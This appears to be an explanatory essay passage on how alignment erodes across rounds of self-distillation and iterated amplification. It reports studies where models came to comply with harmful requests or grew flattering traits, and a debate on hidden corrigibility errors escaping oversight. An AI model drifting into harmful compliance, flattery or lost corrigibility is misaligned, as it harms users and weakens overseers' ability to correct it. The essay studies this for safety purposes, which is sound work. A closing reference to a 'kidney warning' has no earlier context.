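A model can become less aligned over repeated rounds of distillation while remaining competent. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the same model as teacher and student, but gave the teacher a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". The student learned to answer as if it had seen the cue, then became the next teacher. They trained on 20 harmful requests that the original model had handled safely. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance on maths and following instructions held up.

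Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changed the first few words of each answer and that later rounds amplified the change. The effect grew with model size, so a larger student would not have prevented it. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not produce the effect, and neither did randomly chosen harmless prompts. Their figures come from the stage of training when the models were most harmful, and no one in the loop checked the answers, although the person in an amplified system should. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that intent always outlasts competence.

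Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) reported a less alarming result in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as flattery, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every round started from the original model, traits mostly stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 trials with generated documents, traits grew in only 12. Traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's.

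The two studies are compatible, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also carried the model's parameters from one round to the next. Restarting from the original model may therefore stop a bad trait from growing. But Roe and colleagues consider fading good because most of their traits were undesirable. If caution fades in the same way, each new student will be a little less careful than the last. More training examples helped traits last, in some cases for at least 20 rounds.

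### Hidden errors in learned corrigibility

One critic of iterated amplification argues that it fails even if voting works. Voting removes only the errors that a good copy can recognise, so a small hidden error survives, appears in thousands of copies and influences the next student in many ways. The critic expects such errors because the student sees what the person did but not the memories and reasons behind it. The student learns how corrigible people behave without learning the concept of corrigibility, so its behaviour may be slightly wrong in new situations. Voting keeps each generation close to the previous one, not to the original, so the series can drift from the original in steps too small for anyone to notice.

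Christiano replies in *universality and security amplification* that corrigible copies help to find mistakes, since he expects each copy in a group to make an honest effort to notice and correct errors. If a copy behaves incorrigibly only by chance, perhaps on one day in a million, a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one such copy. He treats situations that could make every copy fail together as a separate problem, called security amplification. The hidden errors belong to that harder problem because all the copies inherit them from the same student.

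The dispute is about how much of the deviation each round corrects. If the steps are random and nothing corrects them, the typical distance from the original after 100 rounds is 10 steps, and it keeps growing. If each round corrects a tenth of the existing deviation, the distance levels off at about 2.3 steps. Christiano hopes for this kind of basin, but it exists only for errors that somebody in the loop can detect. If the steps all go in the same direction, as they might when each student is slightly biased toward reassuring summaries, the uncorrected distance after 100 rounds is 100 steps.

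Engineers who compare each student only with its own teacher would see only the small change from each round. They could instead compare every student with a fixed reference, such as the original person's decisions or an early student. An earlier model can also help with repairs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that lost useful habits in one stage of training. Distilling it again from its parent recovered 81% of the loss on the six affected tests, but also changed behaviour that had needed no repair. Going back to an earlier model would not restore the kidney warning if that model had never learned it.
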